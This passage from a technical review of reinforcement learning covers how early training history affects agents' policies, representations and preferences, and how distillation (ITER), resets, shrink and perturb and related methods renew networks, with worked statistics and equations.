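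Random variation can look like an effect of training history. Two of the task orders differed only in their last two tasks but gave exactly opposite rankings of the four algorithms. Li and colleagues traced both rankings to random variation in the first stage, before the two orders diverged.

They also show how to calculate the share of variation a factor would appear to explain by chance. If repeated runs have $\nu_W$ degrees of freedom and a factor has $\nu$, the factor would by chance account for $\nu/\nu_W$ times the share of variation that lies between repeated runs. When they left out the first stage, order accounted for about 26% of the variation in distance error and repeated runs for 52%. The 24 orders have 23 degrees of freedom and the repeated runs have $24 \times 4 \times 2 = 192$, so order would account for about $23/192 \times 52\% \approx 6\%$ by chance. Order therefore still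 had some effect once the bad start was excluded, but a far smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

Researchers should also choose their measures before they see the results. Li and colleagues tried 300 ways to summarise a task order as a single number and kept one that correlated well with performance, but that number mostly reflected where the smallest task came in the order. They call this part of their work exploratory and recommend choosing such measures in advance.

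### Comparing actions and later learning

The simplest way to compare two policies is to count the states in which their most likely actions differ, but this ignores how strongly each policy favours an action. Policies that go up with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing even though they are almost the same, while policies that go up with probabilities 0.99 and 0.51 count as agreeing.

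The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the full probabilities. With $m$ as the average of the two policies' action probabilities in a state, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi_1(a)\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{m(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi_2(a)\log\frac{\pi_2(a)}{m(a)}$$

It is zero for identical policies and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for policies that never choose the same action. If up and right are the only options, it is about 0.0002 for the first pair above and 0.19 for the second.

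The measured disagreement between two policies depends on which states are compared. Each policy visits its own states, so a fair sample takes equal numbers from both. Even then, an average over states can understate a difference. Suppose two maze agents make the same move in every square except the start, where one goes up and the other goes right. They disagree in only one of the 15 squares from which they can move, yet their paths share only the start and the goal. Neither the disagreement rate nor the overlap between paths shows whether a difference matters. Here, the choice of first move doesn't affect the return, but a single wrong move elsewhere could ruin an episode.

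A test of behavior in unseen states must use states that neither group saw in training. The bottom corridor would be a poor choice in the blocked-corridor experiment because one group trained there. It also helps to record whether the agent achieves anything, since an agent that reaches neither of two objects may be unable to navigate the new environment, which is different from preferring one object to the other. No set of tests covers every situation, so agreement on the chosen tests cannot prove that two policies are the same.

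Tests of current behaviour can also miss differences in how well agents learn later. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) built archives of a few hundred competent but different variants of agents trained on small gridworld tasks. The variants that did best on their original task were often not the best starting points for learning a new one. Lillo and Cheney chose between candidates by briefly training each one on the new task, resetting the optimiser each time so that its stored momentum did not affect the result. The same kind of trial could reveal differences between agents with equal rewards and different histories.

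### Comparing representations

Researchers cannot simply compare two networks unit by unit, because a feature that one network computes in its seventh unit may be in the hundredth unit of another, or spread over many. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing how the networks arrange a set of inputs relative to each other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. In its linear form,

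$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other. Mutlu used it for the digit networks.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how sensitive training is to small early changes, uses CKA partly because it works even when a layer has more units than there are test inputs. But according to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), CKA can indicate similarity where there is none, depending on the ratio of units to inputs. For two networks with $p$ units of pure, independent noise and $n$ inputs, the formula above gives about $p/(p+n)$. With 500 units,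 that is 0.91 for 50 inputs and 0.09 for 5,000. The bias comes mainly from comparing each input with itself, which the version of CKA used in *The Butterfly Effect* leaves out.

Two networks with the same history also differ somewhat. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same single task with different seeds could have noticeably different representations, though training on several tasks at once made them more alike. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), which compares neural representations across subjects, found that the seed accounted for 57–69% of the variance in the representational measures. As with the digit networks, the comparison therefore needs a same-history baseline. If pairs with the same history differ by 0.12 on average and pairs with different histories by 0.14, history accounts for only 0.02 of the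 difference.

CKA is also a poor guide to how a difference between networks affects their behavior. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* cites earlier evidence that CKA can change substantially while a network's function stays the same. CKA also depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so it may barely change when networks differ in a feature that varies little but decides an important action. Update rank can't replace CKA, because two networks could have the same update rank but quite different features.

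### Internal differences behind near-optimal policies

A gridworld experiment shows how much networks with near-optimal policies can differ internally. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a simulated mouse has to find cheese in an 11×11 grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. Training often passes through three phases. The mouse first ignores the cheese and moves up or left at random, then heads for the top-left corner, and finally goes straight to the cheese wherever it is.

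To look inside these agents, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, measured how each part of the network responds to a small change in the task. The susceptibility of a component $C$ to a starting state $s$ is

$$\chi_C(s) = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[O_C]\,\Big|_{h=0}$$

where $h$ is the amount by which starting state $s$ becomes more common. $O_C$ is the loss of return from changing only the weights in $C$, and the expectation is over weights close to the trained ones, with $n\beta$ setting how close. Roughly, a positive susceptibility means that more starts from $s$ would make the component's solution more complex, and a negative one means that they would make it simpler. Researchers can estimate the value by sampling weights around the trained network, without training it again.

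When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, the task favoured no direction. Even so, early in the final phase, when the policy was already close to optimal, 79% of 101 runs treated one or two of the four main directions differently from the rest internally. The directions varied between runs and depended mainly on the initial weights. For ten runs from one set of initial weights and ten from another, the CKA distance between patterns of susceptibilities averaged 0.024 within a set and 0.971 between sets. Groups with unrelated initial weights could therefore look very different for reasons unrelated to the history under test. This is a good reason to give matched runs the same initial weights, as Mutlu did. The authors expect randomness during training to matter more in other environments, since each of their updates averaged over about 600,000 steps of experience.

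In another version of the task, 79 of 104 runs went through the corner-seeking phase and 25 skipped it. Susceptibilities still differed between the two groups at the end of training ($p = 0.00016$), mostly because agents that reached the final phase later had less time to simplify their internal solution before training stopped. When Elliott and colleagues compared all the agents 6,000 updates after they entered the final phase, the difference between the groups was no longer significant ($p = 0.15$), though a weak correlation with time spent in the corner-seeking phase remained. Comparing agents after equal total training therefore mixes the effect of what they learned early with the effect of mastering the final task late. Comparing them again at an equal time after mastery helps to separate the two effects. The experiment also only observed which runs skipped the phase, so whatever made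 a run skip it could have affected the final network in other ways.

Elliott and colleagues got a different result from another internal test. They recorded a network's activations before and after mirroring the cheese to the other side of the mouse, then added increasing amounts of the difference to the original activations until the mouse stopped choosing to move towards the cheese. In the uniform task, the directions that stood out in the susceptibilities were harder to disrupt in this way. By the end of training, directions met the susceptibility criterion in only 2 of 97 runs, but those that had met it earlier were still harder to disrupt. In the version with the corner-seeking phase, resistance was more uneven in agents that had skipped the phase than in agents that had gone through it, the reverse of what a simple leftover from that phase would produce. The effect of history can therefore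 seem to have faded on one internal measure while another still shows an asymmetry.

Susceptibilities also take a lot of compute to measure. Elliott and colleagues estimate that the sampling took about 9,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as training all the models, even though the grid was small enough to calculate returns exactly.

### Maze agents with one or two goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how early training changes what agents do in unseen environments. Their agents saw randomly generated 8×8 mazes as images and had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals.

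Brown and Young used PPO to train one agent on each of 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained the copies for another 3 million steps, each on a different red or black goal. They didn't use blue goals in this second round because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image and should give symmetrical results. The 12 original agents and 96 copies make up the 108 agents in the main analysis.

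Each test maze contained two objects, whereas the agents had only ever seen one at a time in training. Brown and Young added the color green and two new shapes, for 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing one object over another, so they could have chosen erratically.

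To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings, separately for each agent. The probability that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance and a lead of 400 points a 91% chance. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. This figure covers the full study of 298 agents, which included 190 trained in mazes that sometimes had a second, unrewarded object. The agents did have stable preferences that carried over to new combinations.

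Brown and Young measured the agents' preference for a feature, such as red, by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross shape had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young also compared training sequences that differed only in one feature of the first goal, and found the same pattern on average across all the two-stage agents. Since the second goal was the same in each comparison, this is path dependence in the narrow sense.

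When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature stayed weak. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross preferred red more strongly, but it cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young found that the order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature, but found no strong effect of order when they had nothing in common. Reversing the order is a looser test of path dependence, because it also changes which task comes last.

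The main weakness is that each training sequence was run only once, so much of the difference between any two agents could be due to chance. Brown and Young argue that the many symmetrical combinations of goals play a similar role to repeated seeds, which is reasonable for the averages. But the 96 two-stage agents all descend from the same 12 first-stage networks, so they provide fewer than 96 independent tests of first-stage effects. The design also does not show how much two agents with the same history would differ. The comparisons do not match agents on final reward, so incomplete learning in the second stage might explain part of the persistence.

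### Predicting preferences from the sequence of goals

Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of goals alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $w$. An object is a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones that marks its colour and shape, and its value to the simulated agent is

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

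The matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent learns to prefer each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. When the simulated agent faces objects $a$ and $b$, it reaches $a$, $b$ or neither with probabilities proportional to $e^{v(\phi_a)}$, $e^{v(\phi_b)}$ and 1.

In a stage with a single goal $g$, the agent reaches the goal with probability $\Pi = \sigma(v^g)$, where $v^g$ is the goal's value and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model adjusts $w$ to increase $\Pi + \tau h(\Pi)$, where $h$ is the entropy, which rewards some remaining uncertainty. The gradient is

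$$(1 - \tau v^g)\,\sigma(v^g)\big(1 - \sigma(v^g)\big)\, S^\top \phi^{(g)}$$

This always lies along $S^\top \phi^{(g)}$ and becomes zero when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If training continues until then, starting from $w_0$, the result is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi^{(g)} \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi^{(g)}$$

So training makes the smallest change to $w$ that gives the goal its full value. It leaves everything else alone.

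A simplified case shows how this produces the main findings. Suppose that all features learn at the same rate without affecting each other, all values start at zero, and the full value of a goal is 1. Training on a red cross then gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. If the agent trained on a red diamond first, red is already worth 0.5 when training on the red cross begins, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 and gain 0.25 each.

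| Training sequence | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the shared feature is stronger, the new one is weaker than it would have been alone, and the old preference for diamonds remains. Reversing the stages swaps the values of cross and diamond. In the last row, the goals share no features, so reversing them would make no difference. The old preferences survive because nothing in the second stage trains against them.

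Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. The full model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage scored 0.204, so an agent's earlier goals clearly helped predict its choices. A version that used all the goals but ignored their order scored 0.153, close to the full model's score. No model that simply adds up feature values could score below 0.125 on these data.

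The model also did well on agents unlike those used to fit it. When Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents, it scored 0.185 on two-stage agents (lower is better). A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.202, and one that used only the last stage scored 0.264. Including order helped more clearly here, but what an agent had trained on still mattered much more than the order of its training.

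Because the model does not use the networks' activations, a good fit to choices does not show that the networks themselves work this way. The model also requires goals that divide neatly into colour and shape. All the agents used the same convolutional architecture and algorithm in one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. The architecture probably explains the stronger effect of shape, since other work has found the same tendency in convolutional networks. It is unknown whether early preferences would survive many more stages, or a final stage that penalised them.

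### Comparing histories before and after distillation

To test whether distillation removes the effect of training history, researchers can train several teachers with each history, distil each teacher into a fresh network, and compare the gap between histories among the students with the gap among the teachers. In the invented example below, each of two histories has three teachers, and each teacher has one student. All the agents take a test in which they can go to object A or object B. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent chooses A, with students in the same order as their teachers.

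| Agents | First history | Second history | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Students | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.05 |

The gap falls by almost 90%, and it would be tempting to conclude that distillation has removed the effect of history. But the standard deviation within each history has doubled, from 0.05 to 0.10. With three students on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is

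$$0.05 \pm 2.78\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{3} + \frac{0.10^2}{3}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.23$$

or about −0.18 to 0.28. The upper end is more than 60% of the original gap. The sample size here is the number of independently trained agents, and playing more test episodes with the same six students would not make up for having so few.

The evidence that the gap shrank is much stronger. Subtracting each teacher's rate from its student's gives changes of −0.20, −0.30 and −0.25 for the first history and +0.20, +0.10 and +0.15 for the second. The average changes differ by 0.40, with a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.51. These six pairs support the claim that distillation reduced the effect of history, but not that it removed the effect. Estimating the remaining gap to within ±0.05 would take about 32 students per history, assuming the same spread.

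In both groups in the example, the teachers with the highest and lowest rates have the students with the highest and lowest rates, respectively. The students may have inherited differences between teachers with the same history, even as the difference between the two histories shrank. With only one student per teacher, we can't distinguish this inheritance from randomness in distillation. Distilling each teacher into several students with different initial weights would make that possible.

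The gap could also be smaller because the students copied their teachers badly and are picking objects at random, since both groups choose A about half the time. Experimenters should therefore check that the students match their teachers' reward on the final task and still reach one of the objects in most test episodes. It is also useful to compare the students with fresh agents trained only on the final task. If those agents choose A 30% of the time, students at 50% and 45% have become more like each other but not like agents with neither history.

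If each student learns from states that its own teacher visited, the two groups of students receive different data, which could cause some of the remaining gap. Giving all the students the same mixture of states removes that difference, but some teachers then have to supply actions for states they rarely visited. Running both versions would show how much of the gap depends on the states and how much on the teachers' action probabilities. Continuing to train the original teachers for as long as distillation takes would show whether the gap would have shrunk without a fresh network.

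## How to carry out repeated distillation into fresh networks

ITER alternates ordinary reinforcement learning with copying into a new network. Igl and colleagues ran it with PPO but designed it to work with many other algorithms. It has five steps:

1. Train a policy and a value function by ordinary reinforcement learning. This network is the teacher.
2. Create a student with newly drawn random weights.
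3. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities and values on states from the teacher's experience.
4. Discard the teacher and let the student act in its place.
5. Go back to step 1, with the student as the new teacher.

The image classifiers with a bad start still gave the right answers on their training data and went wrong mainly on new images. The method relies on the same being true of an agent, so that its outputs on training states are good targets for a student even if the features that produce them are poor.

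Distillation trains the student to match only the teacher's outputs on a limited set of states. The student has to learn its own features to produce those outputs, and its training data change much less than the teacher's did. Copying the teacher's weights would be the easiest way to imitate it perfectly, but the copy would also inherit the teacher's features, its actions in unseen states and its difficulty in learning anything new.

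### The four terms of the loss

Write $\pi_T$ and $V_T$ for the teacher's policy and value function, and $\pi_S$ and $V_S$ for the student's. The student minimises

$$L_{\text{student}} = \big(\alpha_\pi L_{\text{policy}} + \alpha_V L_{\text{value}}\big) + \big(L_{\text{action}} + \lambda L_{\text{TD}}\big)$$

The first two terms are for imitation:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\big(V_T(s) - V_S(s)\big)^2\right]$$

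The averages are over states that the teacher visits. The policy term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when the two give the same probabilities. Suppose the maze teacher goes up from the starting square with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01. The divergence is about 0.64 for a new student that goes either way half the time, 0.07 for one that goes up with probability 0.9, and 4.5 for one that goes right with probability 0.99. The divergence weights each action by the teacher's probability, so it is largest when the student gives a low probability to actions that the teacher often takes.

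A distilled student avoids much of the non-stationarity that the teacher faced, as the value term illustrates. In the earlier bootstrapping example, the target for the starting square reached 0.48 only in the eighth round of updates. A student of the finished agent is trained to match that value from the first update.

The other two terms let the student learn from the rewards in the same data:

$$L_{\text{action}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_S(a \mid s)\,\bot(\rho A)\right], \qquad L_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\bot(\rho)\,A^2\right]$$

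$$\rho = \frac{\pi_S(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)}, \qquad A = r + \gamma\,\bot V_S(s') - V_S(s)$$

The advantage $A$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the student's value function predicted. Training treats whatever follows $\bot$ as a constant. $L_{\text{action}}$ makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and $L_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual squared temporal-difference error.

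Both terms are off-policy, meaning the student learns from actions another policy chose. The ratio $\rho$ corrects for this. If the student goes right half the time and the teacher 1% of the time, each recorded move to the right counts 50 times. Such large weights make learning erratic, so Igl and colleagues used PPO's version of these losses in practice. With their settings, making a good action more likely no longer lowers the loss once its probability is 1.2 times the teacher's.

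The student's loss includes reward terms because imitation is never perfect, and a student that only imitates may earn less than its teacher when it takes over. The imitation weights start at $\alpha_\pi = 1$ and $\alpha_V = 0.5$ and fall linearly to zero over the distillation phase, so by the end the student is learning from reward alone. Other reasonable starting values made no difference in preliminary experiments. The paper's main text and pseudocode reduce both weights to zero, but its notes on ProcGen have $\alpha_V$ rising from 0.5 to 1, which is probably a mistake.

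The reward terms apply at full strength from the first update, and $L_{\text{TD}}$ uses the student's own value estimates as targets. The student therefore still fits some of the shifting, bootstrapped targets that distillation is meant to avoid, though the teacher's values should make these targets more stable. Only a student trained solely to imitate a fixed teacher on fixed data avoids non-stationarity entirely.

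### Should the student learn from reward?

Learning from reward during distillation seems to improve the student's performance. Igl and colleagues found that removing the reward terms made their ProcGen agents worse. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) compared a method that combines PPO with a distillation loss against two kinds of pure distillation, on four ProcGen and four Atari games, with students larger than their teachers. On ProcGen training levels, students that also learned from reward reached 95% of their teacher's score, compared with 86% for both kinds of pure distillation. On Atari, the three methods were too close to separate (116% against 113%). Students trained by PPO without a teacher reached 44% on the ProcGen training levels and 38% on Atari, so most of the benefit came from the teacher.

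To study training history, I would train one student purely by imitation and another that also learns from reward. The second student gets extra reinforcement learning as well as fresh weights, and either could explain a change in its behaviour. Pure imitation isolates the effect of the fresh network, but the student may play worse than its teacher.

### Where the student's data come from

Freezing the teacher and letting it keep playing while the student learns would be the cleanest way to get data, but the agent would then use much of its play for copying without getting any better. Igl and colleagues therefore proposed two ways to reuse the teacher's training data.

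In sequential training, the agent stores the last $N$ transitions that it used to update the teacher, and the student learns from this store once the teacher has stopped training. The teacher and the data are both fixed by then. $N$ is hard to choose because a student can overfit a small store, while a large one includes old states that the current teacher seldom visits and may no longer handle well. The store also takes up memory.

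In parallel training, the student learns from each new batch of data at the same time as the teacher, so no data has to be stored. The teacher keeps changing while the student copies it, which brings back some non-stationarity. Igl and colleagues accepted this because a teacher that is already competent changes far less during one phase than a policy that starts from random play changes as it learns. The two versions performed about equally well, and they used the parallel one for their main experiments because it was easier to tune. It needs no extra play, but it needs more computation because each batch updates two networks.

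I think the sequential version is better for an experiment on the effects of history, despite the tuning it needs. Its teacher and store are fixed, so it is clear which policy the student is supposed to copy. A parallel student copies a teacher that keeps changing, and may pick up something from each stage.

### How long and how often to distil

Igl and colleagues set the length of a phase by increasing it until return no longer dropped when the student replaced the teacher. For ProcGen, they tuned it on BigFish alone, in steps of 10 million frames, and used the result for all the games. With parallel training, phases somewhat longer than this minimum worked about as well.

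| Setting on ProcGen | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial reinforcement learning | 50 million frames per GPU |
| Each distillation phase | 70 million frames per GPU |
| Whole run | 250 million frames per GPU, on three training GPUs |
| Starting imitation weights | 1 for the policy, 0.5 for the value function |
| Weight of the temporal-difference term | 0.5 |

After the initial phase, each new student started as soon as the previous one took over, with no separate period of reinforcement learning in between. On ProcGen, the first student replaced its teacher at 120 million frames and the second at 190 million. A third would have needed until 260 million, after the end of the run, so there were only two replacements. In Multiroom, where the agent crosses a series of rooms to reach a goal, the initial phase and each distillation phase lasted 40 million frames.

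Igl and colleagues repeat the distillation because each new student continues training with reinforcement learning, which exposes it to changing data until it converges. They recommend distilling as often as the minimum phase length allows, although the number of rounds had little effect on their results.

The alternative is to distil once, after training has finished. This is much simpler, because the teacher no longer changes and a failed student can be discarded without interrupting anything. It also suits cases where one already has a trained agent and wants to know what a fresh network changes. However, the fresh network then can't influence training. A student that replaces its teacher halfway through training can use its better features to learn faster and to reach states that the old network would not have reached.

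Each extra round can also introduce copying errors. If a student misses a rarely used skill, its own student will miss it too, unless reinforcement learning restores the skill in between. Keeping a copy of each teacher is therefore sensible, although ITER discards them.

### What failure looks like

The usual sign of failure is a sudden drop in return when the student takes over, followed by a slow recovery. Small errors can cause this because they add up over an episode. A maze teacher that picks the right move with probability 0.99 at every step makes all eight moves correctly 92% of the time, while a student that picks it with probability 0.9 does so only 43% of the time. In the maze a wrong move adds a few steps, but in many games it ends the episode.

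Igl and colleagues also showed the effects of a wrong phase length in Boxoban, a puzzle in which the agent moves four boxes onto four targets. One length worked well for the first 500 million steps but then became too short, because the policy had become much better and more complex, and a student needed longer to copy it. Doubling the phase length from the start slowed training. They did not try lengthening the phases during a run, since stopping distillation early was enough to get the best results.

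The right length of distillation depends on how much the teacher has learned, so a length tuned early in training can fail later even if the settings don't change. Running the rule once at the start, as on BigFish, is safe only if the policy does not become much harder to copy.

A steady return when the student replaces the teacher also doesn't prove that behaviour is unchanged, because a student that learns from reward can match its teacher's score with a different policy. Measuring the divergence between the two policies just before the switch, on states kept out of the student's training, would reveal the difference.

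### Other ways to renew a network

Several other methods bring new weights into an ageing network. They differ most in what they carry over from the old agent.

| Method | What is new | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| ITER | All weights | The teacher's outputs and its data |
| Full reset | All weights | Stored experience |
| Partial reset | The last layers | Stored experience and the earlier layers |
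| AltNet | All weights | Experience gathered by a second network |
| Shrink and perturb | A share of every weight | The rest of every weight |
| Plasticity injection | A trainable copy of the last layers | The whole old network |
| Hare and Tortoise | No random weights | An average of recent weights |

Resets are the simplest option. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) proposed them to counter what they called the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In an extreme demonstration, they let an agent collect 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot and then updated it 100,000 times on those points. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further transitions of normal training.

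In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly. A fresh agent that started with the failed agent's data learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the fault was in the network. The passive networks described earlier failed on another network's data, but the fresh agent also acted for itself, so it could find and correct its own mistakes.

The remedy is to reset the last layers, or the whole network if it is small, to new random weights at regular intervals. The agent keeps learning from its replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer at each reset seriously harmed performance. In the table below, each score is the average over the middle half of the results, and the two sets of tasks use different scales.

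| Agent and tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen as images | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped agents that reused their data most. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. They also helped when the new weights came from the same random seed as the original ones, so the problem came from training rather than from unlucky initial weights.

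As Nikishin and colleagues point out, ITER passes knowledge on through the old network's outputs, while a reset passes it on through stored data. Both methods therefore let earlier training influence the new policy. In the maze example, a student of the agent that goes up inherits its route. After a full reset, the agent has no old policy to copy, but its buffer is full of trips along the upper corridor, which may well lead it back to the same route.

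PPO has no replay buffer because it is on-policy, meaning it learns only from what its current policy has just done. Klein and colleagues warn that without a buffer, a full reset could erase everything the agent has learned, though it may work if resets are rare enough. ITER addressed this problem in 2021.

*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) keeps two networks, one that acts and one that only learns from the data. At fixed intervals the learner takes over, and the network that had been acting gets fresh weights and becomes the learner. Return does not collapse after a reset because an untrained network never acts. With PPO on a simulated four-legged walker, AltNet reached nearly twice the return of plain PPO, while return collapsed with ordinary resets. In robot tasks with SAC, where a buffer was available, AltNet's average return over training was about 12% higher than that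 of ordinary resets.

AltNet's version for PPO is close to parallel ITER without the imitation terms, because the new network learns from the old network's data but is never given its action probabilities. Comparing the two methods would show how much the imitation adds, but Maheshwari and colleagues did not do this, and their PPO result comes from one task.

### Methods that keep part of the old network

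Shrink and perturb mixes the current weights with new random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\psi$$

Here $\psi$ is a fresh draw of initial weights. Setting $\alpha$ too high changes little, while setting it too low makes the agent forget what it learned. According to Klein and colleagues, one successful Atari agent used $\alpha \approx 0.8$ for its early layers and reset the last ones completely. In the image experiments by Lee and colleagues, shrink and perturb improved test accuracy on all four datasets after a bad start, where methods for preserving trainability had not. They kept only 20% of each trained weight, a much more drastic change than the one to the Atari agent's early layers.

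Plasticity injection is designed to change nothing at the moment of use. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, freeze the last layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of a new set:

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

Only the first copy, $\theta'_1$, learns. If the old layers output 5.0 and each new copy outputs 0.3, the total is still 5.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 5.0. As the first copy changes, it corrects the old output. The method needs no buffer and the agent's return does not drop, but it takes more memory and computing time.

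On 57 Atari games, one injection after 50 million of 200 million frames gave a score about 20% higher than other methods applied during training, including resets and shrink-and-perturb. Injection can also help diagnose why an agent has stopped improving. In Phoenix, an agent whose score had stalled doubled its final return after an injection, which suggests that its network had lost plasticity. In Assault, an injection made no difference because the agent was failing to explore. But injection is poorly suited to removing the influence of history, because the old layers stay in the sum permanently.

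Hare and Tortoise, by Lee and colleagues, uses two sets of weights. The hare learns normally, and the tortoise is a running average of the hare:

$$\theta_{\text{tortoise}} \leftarrow \mu\,\theta_{\text{tortoise}} + (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{hare}}$$

Hare and Tortoise periodically resets the network being trained (the hare) to a slow-moving average of its weights (the tortoise). Many agents already keep such an average for other reasons, so the reset takes one extra line of code. On Atari with limited play, Hare and Tortoise raised one agent's score from 0.243 to 0.287. Resetting the last layers every 20,000 steps raised it further, to 0.332, while shrink and perturb lowered it to 0.139. Adding Hare and Tortoise to a stronger agent that already used both last-layer resets and shrink and perturb raised its score from 0.826 to 0.891.

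Each restart takes the hare back only a short way. In the Atari experiments $\mu$ was 0.995, so the weight of any past state of the hare in the average halves about every 138 updates, and the restarts were 4,000 updates apart. The hare therefore returns to an average of its states over the last few hundred updates. This may undo recent harmful changes, but it cannot undo what happened early in training.

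### A comparison of remedies with PPO

Juliani and Ash ran the broadest test of such methods with an on-policy algorithm. Besides the two conditions described earlier, in which new mazes join or replace the old ones, they tested a third in which the mazes stay the same but the positions in the image are shuffled differently in each round. They ran five seeds per method and again used the agent with a full reset before every round as the basis for comparison.

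The methods included a gentler form of shrink and perturb, which mixes in one millionth of new random weights after every update. At that rate, an old weight would lose half its value after about 693,000 updates if training did nothing to restore it. The methods also included layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard range, and regenerative regularisation, which penalises weights for moving away from their initial values.

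The table gives $t$-values for the change in reward on unseen mazes between the first and last rounds. Positive values mean a method did worse than the full reset, and values beyond about ±2.3 are significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Shuffled images | New mazes replace old | New mazes join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3.00 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Reset of the final layer | 2.45 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
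| Plasticity injection | 3.60 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Layer normalisation | 6.96 | −0.81 | 0.44 |
| Shrink and perturb | 0.91 | −0.78 | −1.02 |
| Gentle shrink and perturb | 2.18 | −0.05 | −0.53 |
| Regenerative regularisation | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Gentle shrink and perturb with layer normalisation | 0.24 | −2.35 | −1.79 |

Plasticity injection and final-layer resets, which had worked well for agents with replay buffers, did not help here. Methods that pull all the weights back towards a fresh state did much better. Results were similar on CoinRun, a ProcGen game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, agents with gentle shrink and perturb or regenerative regularisation also earned more than agents without either. Juliani and Ash concluded that gentle shrink and perturb with layer normalisation was the best choice overall.

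I would not rely heavily on the ranking, because almost all the significant differences are in the shuffled condition, which was also used to tune each method. In the other two conditions, even the agent with no remedy was not significantly worse than the full reset, so the harm described earlier for agents that kept their weights is a trend in five seeds, not a firm result. The only significant value in the columns for those two conditions, −2.35, is unremarkable among dozens of tests.

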